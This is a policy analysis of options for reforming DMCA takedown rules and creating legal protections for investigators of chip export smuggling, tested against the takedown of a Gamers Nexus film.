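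## Options for reforming safe harbors

The term "safe harbor" is used for two kinds of legal protection. A platform safe harbor, such as section 512 of the DMCA, protects websites from liability for what their users post. An investigator safe harbor protects people from liability for defined kinds of good-faith research. No general American law gives chip investigators this second kind of protection.

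Reforming the rules on takedown notices would do little to protect researchers from lawsuits over copying, and vice versa, because the two threats come from different laws. If Congress made false takedown notices expensive, a trading site could still sue a researcher for copying its listings. If Congress protected the copying instead, a reseller could still use a copyright complaint to get the researcher's film removed.

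Four questions help to compare the proposals: whether the change would have kept the Gamers Nexus film online in August 2025, what burden it would place on an honest rights holder, how someone could abuse it, and who could adopt it (Congress, a platform or a funder). The film is a demanding test because a change aimed at impostors would not have helped. Bloomberg seems to have owned the footage and, according to a security guard, had reviewed its claim by hand.

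### What the Copyright Office recommended

The U.S. Copyright Office published a study of section 512 in May 2020, after five years of roundtables and tens of thousands of written comments. It recommended no wholesale changes, but concluded that the balance Congress intended between platforms and copyright owners had tilted. Several of its suggestions would help owners. It asked Congress to clarify when platforms must act on obvious infringement without a notice, and to consider whether a notice must give the exact address of every copy. Either change could lead platforms to remove more lawful material, because they would be acting on vaguer information.

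The Office defended the courts' test for false notices, which depends on what the sender actually believed. It pointed out that Congress had written an objective standard into another part of the DMCA but not this one, and it feared that a stricter rule would deter valid notices. The Office suggested that if Congress wanted to penalize careless senders, it could add liability for "reckless disregard" of a notice's accuracy, perhaps with a lighter penalty. It also questioned the *Lenz* ruling. In its view, a court should decide whether the material infringes before asking what the sender knew, so an owner who never considered fair use would not be liable if the use did infringe.

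The U.S. Copyright Office (2020) thought the wait of 10 to 14 business days after a counter-notice was too long for lawful speech and too short for a copyright owner to prepare a lawsuit. In a letter to two senators that June, it suggested a small-claims tribunal. Failing that, it proposed handling counter-notices about certain kinds of protected speech faster and giving owners of newly released films more time.

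That December, Congress created the Copyright Claims Board, a tribunal that can hear complaints about false notices and award up to $30,000, but a sender accused of abuse can decline to take part. The board has also made it cheaper to keep a film offline, because a copyright owner can now stop the platform from restoring it by filing an infringement claim there, for an initial fee of $40, instead of a federal lawsuit. The uploader can opt out once she is served, but by then a news story may be weeks old.

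Since then, Congress has paid more attention to piracy than to false notices. A House hearing on 30 June 2026 focused on online piracy and unauthorised AI replicas of people, according to Legis1's *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms* (2026). The DEFEND IP Act, which members of both parties introduced in September, targets foreign piracy, according to the Office of Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Supporters of a rule on false notices might do best to seek an amendment to such a bill, since the 1998 law was itself a bargain between platforms and copyright owners.

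### Cox v. Sony and the motive to remove

Platforms remove disputed material partly because they fear liability for it. The Supreme Court gave them less reason to fear it on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox, an internet provider, had received more than 163,000 infringement notices and cut off only a handful of customers, and a jury had ordered it to pay $1 billion. The court ruled that Cox was not liable for contributing to its customers' infringement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), such liability requires intent, not just knowledge that customers infringe. A copyright owner can show intent only if the company encouraged the infringement or supplied a service tailored to it.

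Under earlier case law, a host that ignored a specific notice could be liable, and section 512 protected it if it removed the material. If knowledge no longer creates liability, the host needs that protection less. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, wrote that the majority had made the safe harbor obsolete. The law professors Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, reply that Congress always left the underlying liability to the courts. They consider the ruling clear for internet providers but think it leaves the question open for hosts such as YouTube.

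Lower courts have reached different results since the Cox ruling. The photographer Michael Grecco's company says Twitter ignored its notices about 111 works, and a California judge let most of its case continue six days after the ruling. She accepted that ignoring a notice could make Twitter a direct infringer, a theory the Supreme Court's ruling does not address. Goldman's *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* (2026) criticises that reasoning and notes that another California judge rejected a similar argument against YouTube in June. Goldman's *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim* (2026) describes a separate case in which eBay won dismissal in July and Google in August, though the plaintiff had no lawyer.

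The most important test for hosts may be the music publishers' suit against X. Two days after the Supreme Court's *Cox* ruling, X Corp.'s *Notice of Supreme Court Decision and Request for a Status Conference* (2026) argued to a Tennessee court that the publishers' only remaining claim had failed as a matter of law. The publishers were still contesting this in June, according to Complete Music Update (2026). For now, Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) concludes that a host that ignores specific notices may still face a viable claim.

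Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* (2026) expects most companies to keep following the DMCA for extra protection. That seems right, because a platform that wrongly removes a film still loses almost nothing. Even if it faced no liability, YouTube would gain little by refusing a request from a large news company. If Bloomberg had complained in August 2026 instead of August 2025, YouTube would probably still have removed the film.

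The ruling also makes section 512 a weaker tool for reformers. Congress can attach conditions to the safe harbor, such as publishing every notice, but a platform that doesn't need the safe harbor can ignore them. Such a platform would also have no reason to honour the section's counter-notice procedure if it stopped following section 512, so uploaders might lose the only process that restored the Gamers Nexus film. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could make some of the DMCA's requirements mandatory.

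### The 48-hour rule

The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms a strong reason to remove material quickly. When someone validly reports an intimate image posted without their consent, the platform must remove it and any duplicates within 48 hours. The law covers websites and apps that carry users' posts, and each violation can cost $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the rule on 19 May and opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act.

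The Act protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith, and it has no counter-notice procedure or specific penalty for false requests. A platform that is 99 percent sure a request is false still faces an expected penalty of about $531 if it leaves the image up. Removing the image costs almost nothing, so the platform will usually remove it.

Others can copy an intimate image thousands of times in a few days, so a waiting period like the DMCA's would prolong the harm to victims that the Act is meant to stop. The rule should not affect a film about chips, but a reseller could falsely report a scene showing a person as an intimate image, and software working to a deadline might accept the request. The FTC also encourages platforms to share digital fingerprints of removed images, which other sites can use to block copies, so one mistake could keep the scene off other sites as well.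 A penalty for knowingly false requests would reduce this risk without slowing valid ones.

### Changing how takedowns work

#### Penalties for false notices

An objective test would make a sender liable if she "should have known" that a claim was false. It might have helped the volunteer journalists in Waltham, who lost to a careless but sincere sender. Gamers Nexus would have had a harder case, because it would have had to show that no reasonable copyright owner could object to its use of 75 seconds of the owner's footage. Broadcasters sell such clips, so a court might excuse the mistake. A "reckless disregard" test would have helped Gamers Nexus even less if Bloomberg did review the claim by hand.

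A studio can afford a lawyer to check its takedown notices, but a photographer who mistakes a parody for infringement might be sued. Pirates could also threaten to sue copyright owners who complain. But an objective test would still excuse reasonable mistakes, and senders could avoid most of the risk by first asking the uploader for an explanation.

Fixed damages would remove the need to prove a loss. Copyright owners can already choose damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed. The same range for false notices would have meant $11,250 to $450,000 for the 15 Waltham videos, but the group would still have won nothing without a different test. Few cases get far enough for the amount to matter. Goldman told a 2019 roundtable that he had found about 25 cases since 2017, and that fewer than half included a substantive analysis, according to *SESSION 3* (2019) on Tushnet's blog.

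The Copyright Office doubted that private lawsuits, even with higher damages, would deter firms whose business is abusing takedown notices, and thought government enforcement would work better. The FTC is an obvious candidate because it already pursues deceptive business practices. It could act against a reputation firm that back-dates articles for hundreds of clients, though probably not against a broadcaster with a debatable claim.

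#### Keeping journalism up during a dispute

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, asked the Copyright Office for a system that would let platforms restore material immediately when they have good cause, instead of waiting at least ten business days after a counter-notice. Under that system, the film might have been offline for a day or two instead of at least two weeks. Congress could go further and let platforms leave disputed reporting online from the start. The uploader would have to state under penalty of perjury that she used an excerpt for reporting or criticism, and agree that she could be sued in the United States.

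This is the only legal change on the list that would clearly have kept the film on YouTube. It would hurt honest news companies, because their footage also loses value within days. They could still sue for money afterwards, but that would help little if the uploader is abroad and has no assets.

Pirates would call their uploads journalism, so the rule would need a limit on length. If borrowed material could make up no more than 5 percent of an upload, someone posting a two-hour movie would have to add 38 hours of other material, which few viewers would tolerate. But someone reposting a two-minute news clip would need to add only 38 minutes. A second limit, on the share of the original work that could be used, would prevent reposting the whole clip. However, it might also deny protection to Gamers Nexus if Bloomberg had published the president's remarks as a short item. Judges can weigh such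 details case by case, which a simple rule doesn't allow.

#### Human review before a strike

A platform could promise not to give a copyright strike until a person had looked at the video and the uploader's reply. The Copyright Office's letter gives this some support by suggesting that the number of notices that should lead a platform to close an account might depend on the kind of infringement. Sharing full-length works, for example, is more serious than playing part of a song in the background of a home video.

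If each review took ten minutes, it would take about 250 full-time staff to review all of the roughly 2.7 million videos that YouTube removed after webform complaints in 2025. Reviewing only the tenth that uploaders contested would take about 25. Pirates could raise that number by contesting every removal to delay their strikes.

Review before a strike might have spared Gamers Nexus the strike, but the film would still have come down. Techdirt's *NVIDIA's DLSS 5 Demo Video Briefly Taken Down* (2026) reported that automated claims took down Nvidia's DLSS 5 trailer. If so, review before a strike wouldn't have helped there either, because automated claims rarely lead to a strike. A human check before Content ID blocks a company's own trailer would be more useful in that case.

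#### Hidden addresses, public notices and repeat abusers

Congress could let the platform keep a counter-notifier's name and address and release them only when the complainant files a lawsuit. This would matter more to an anonymous researcher in Kuala Lumpur than to Gamers Nexus, a known business. Honest copyright owners would find it harder to decide whether to sue, because they often want to know first whether the uploader has money or has infringed before. Congress would also have to narrow the DMCA's subpoena rule, or complainants could use it to get the address anyway. The Copyright Office wants to clarify that rule, partly so that owners can identify more infringers. Platforms would need to verify the addresses, since a pirate could invent one.

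Publishing every notice in an archive such as Lumen, with private details removed, would let publishers discover silent removals and researchers count false claims. An archive would not have saved the film, because people soon knew who had complained. Rights holders worry that archives help people find pirated copies, but an archive could show the public only the domain of each reported page and give researchers the full address.

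Congress could also require platforms to suspend people who repeatedly send false notices, as the EU's Digital Services Act does. A single sender can do a lot of damage. A Google representative told the Copyright Office that during one week in June 2018, when a fraudulent sender had automated his complaints, more than half of the DMCA notices Google received were fraudulent.

The threshold for suspension is difficult to set. A limit of 100 false notices would suspend an honest company that sends a million a year and gets 0.1 percent, or 1,000, wrong. A limit based on the error rate would avoid this, but an agency could then hide 50 false notices against journalists among a million valid ones. Suspended senders could also open new accounts, as the men whom Google sued in 2023 allegedly did. Platforms may hesitate to ignore a suspended sender's notices, since one might be valid, so Congress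 would have to say that such notices do not count.

| Option | Gamers Nexus film online? | Cost to an honest rights holder | How to game it | Who can adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective test for false notices | Probably not | Risk of being sued over a careless mistake | Threaten to sue honest senders | Congress |
| Fixed damages and legal fees | Probably not | Little, unless the test also changes | Sue over trivial errors | Congress |
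| Keep reporting up during a dispute | Yes | Loss of control while footage is most valuable | Call a pirated clip journalism | Congress, or a platform at its own risk |
| Restore at once after a counter-notice | After a day or two | Similar, but shorter | The same false label | Congress, or a platform at its own risk |
| Human review before a strike | No, but perhaps no strike | Slower penalties for pirates | Contest every claim | Platform |
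| Hide the counter-notifier's address | No | Harder to decide whether to sue | Give a false address | Congress |
| Publish notices | No | Small | Use the archive to find pirated copies | Platform or Congress |
| Suspend repeat abusers | No | Risk for bulk senders | Open new accounts | Platform in part, Congress fully |

### Protecting the investigator

#### A model from AI testing

The closest model for an investigator safe harbor is a proposal to protect researchers who test AI systems for dangerous flaws. Companies' terms of use often forbid the methods these researchers need. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that AI developers commit to a legal safe harbor, under which they would not sue over good-faith research in the public interest that follows established practices for disclosing security flaws, and a technical safe harbor, under which they would not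 close researchers' accounts for it. The most important condition was that a company should not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies.

More than 100 researchers signed a letter supporting a safe harbor for independent testing of AI systems, but Congress did not act. In October 2024 the Copyright Office refused to exempt such testing from the DMCA's prohibition on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' terms and account bans, not from the prohibition. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbor that companies can adopt voluntarily.

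Safe harbors would need two changes to protect chip investigators. First, Congress would have to bind companies and people who would not volunteer. AI developers have a reason to offer safe harbors because they benefit from learning about their flaws, but a smuggler would never agree to be investigated. Voluntary commitments could come only from companies such as Nvidia, server makers, trading sites and data vendors. Second, an investigator should deposit her evidence with a lawyer or report it to BIS before publishing. Security researchers usually tell the company about a flaw first, but doing that here would warn the smuggler.

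#### Scraping

A scraping law could protect anyone who copies web pages that are visible without a login, as long as they use the pages to report on a public matter, limit the load on the site and don't sell the data. The law would have to override both the site's terms of use and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under that act, but the policy does not stop private lawsuits.

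The DMCA's ban on breaking digital locks is a newer threat. Google sued under it over scraping of its search results, and in July 2026 a judge dismissed the suit but let Google refile, as Techdirt reported. If courts accept Google's theory, a researcher who gets past a site's anti-bot check could be liable for copying pages that anyone can read.

Honest website operators would pay some server costs and lose some control over their data. Retailers could pose as researchers to copy rivals' prices, and a foreign intelligence service could collect the names of chip engineers. Banning sale of the data and limiting collection of personal details would prevent some of this abuse, but an intelligence service would ignore both rules.

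#### Teardowns and test purchases

American trade-secret law already allows people to take apart products they bought lawfully. The Copyright Office has also exempted good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices from the ban on breaking digital locks, although it must renew the exemption every three years. A teardown safe harbor would also protect customers from contract terms that forbid them to examine or test a product.

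Investigators may face more legal risk from buying a smuggled chip than from opening it. BIS's General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to buy, store or transport goods while knowing that someone exported them illegally. It has no exception for journalists, so an investigator who knowingly bought a smuggled card as evidence could violate it. No journalist is known to have faced a penalty for this, and prosecutors would have little reason to bring such a case, but an official who disliked a story could still threaten prosecution.

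BIS could create a safe harbor without Congress by authorising small purchases of controlled chips for reporting or research. The rule might limit each buyer to eight chips a year, enough for one standard server, require notice to BIS within 30 days, and forbid resale. Smugglers who are caught could claim to be journalists, so the rule should also require buyers to lodge a dated plan with a lawyer or editor before the purchase. Eight chips are far too few to train a large model. A foreign competitor could still learn from dissecting one, but it could buy its own on the same market.

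#### Leaked documents

The Supreme Court has not decided whether reporters may publish leaked trade secrets. Congress could protect anyone who publishes a leaked document as evidence of an export control violation, provided they did not steal it, pay for the theft or help with it. The protection would need to exclude technical designs, because investigators can expose a smuggled server without publishing how its chips work.

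Honest companies would lose some control over their customer lists and prices, and rivals would read them. A clerk who leaked a document would still depend on whistleblower law for protection. This option is also the easiest for competitors to misuse, since they could steal a rival's contracts and pass them to a friendly website. Foreign hackers could do the same.

#### Conditions against misuse

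Investigators who want protection should disclose who paid for their work. The safe harbor would not cover research that a competitor of the target secretly funded. YMTC has accused Micron of secretly funding such research, but the accusation is unproven. Competitors may have accurate information, so the rule should withhold protection from this research without banning its publication.

Excluding foreigners from a safe harbor would be a mistake, because much of the evidence is in Malaysia, Taiwan and mainland China. A better test is whether a government directs the investigator's work, which would exclude an intelligence officer but not a reporter at an independent broadcaster that receives public money. A spy could lie about this, but would lose the protection if caught. An independent judge, not AI companies alone, should decide disputes about good faith.

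None of these protections would have kept the Gamers Nexus film online, since the complaint was about copyright in a news clip.

| Option | Gamers Nexus film online? | Cost to an honest company | How to game it | Who can adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good-faith scraping | No | Server load and less control over data | Copy rivals' prices or collect engineers' names | Congress, or a website in its own terms |
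| Teardowns and test purchases | No | Small | Claim to be a journalist after being caught with chips | BIS for purchases, Congress for contract terms |
| Receipt of leaked documents | No | Exposure of prices and customers | Pass stolen contracts to a friendly website | Congress |

### What needs no new law

Media liability insurance pays for lawyers, and sometimes damages, when someone sues a publisher for defamation or copyright infringement. The cost depends on how often members of the pool are sued. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 in every 100 insured investigators were sued each year. If each suit cost $39,000, the median that Keating and colleagues estimate, the average cost would be $780 a year per person. If each suit cost $165,572, as it did for CoreCivic's critics, the average would be about $3,300. Real premiums would be higher because people who expect a lawsuit are more likely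 to buy cover. An investigator should also check who controls a settlement, because an insurer may prefer deleting an accurate story to paying for a trial.

A legal-defence fund can hold out longer against a lawsuit, since its purpose is to protect reporting. Reporters Shield, which OCCRP and a New York legal centre launched in 2023, was designed to defend member newsrooms against lawsuits over their reporting. It started with money from the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration has since shut down. A fund for people who investigate American export enforcement should therefore not depend on the American government. It would also need to accept freelancers and unpaid researchers, who are the least likely to have a newsroom's support.

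A platform can also act as a defence fund. In 2015 YouTube announced that it would keep a small number of videos online in the United States despite copyright complaints, because it considered them clear fair use, and would pay up to $1 million in legal costs if the copyright owners sued. The Gamers Nexus film would have stayed up in the United States if YouTube had chosen to protect it this way. But YouTube decides whom to protect, and it may prefer a well-known channel to an obscure researcher with a stronger case.

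Mirrored copies are the cheapest protection, and they kept Gamers Nexus's film available while it was off YouTube. In the Lemmy thread *Gamers Nexus big story about GPU smuggling got taken down*, a user called ChanchoManco linked to a copy on the Internet Archive, and another user found the film on Rumble, a rival video site. But YouTube could not recommend those copies to people who had not heard of the film. American mirrors also receive takedown notices, so an investigator should keep at least one copy with a host in another country. Volunteers who repost the film risk copyright strikes on their own accounts. Mirroring also makes it harder for copyright owners with valid claims to remove infringing work, because they have to pursue every copy.

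An investigator can also save a dated copy of each article in a public archive on the day she publishes it. If someone later back-dates a copy and claims hers infringes it, she can prove which came first. For films, she could prepare a second version that replaces borrowed footage with a transcript or narration. Gamers Nexus could have posted such a version within hours and kept more than 99 percent of its film, but it would have lost the original video's views and given Bloomberg what it wanted.

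| Option | Gamers Nexus film online? | Cost to an honest rights holder | How to game it | Who can adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | No, but it would pay for lawyers | None if the claim is sound and the insurer settles | Buy cover just before a risky story | Investigator or funder |
| Legal-defence fund | No, unless the platform runs it and keeps the film up | Faces a better-funded opponent | Seek money for a story known to be false | Funder or platform |
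| Mirrored copies | Yes, but not on YouTube | Must chase each copy | Hide pirated material abroad | Investigator or funder |
| Version without borrowed footage | Yes, except for the clip | None | Complain about any footage to force edits | Investigator |
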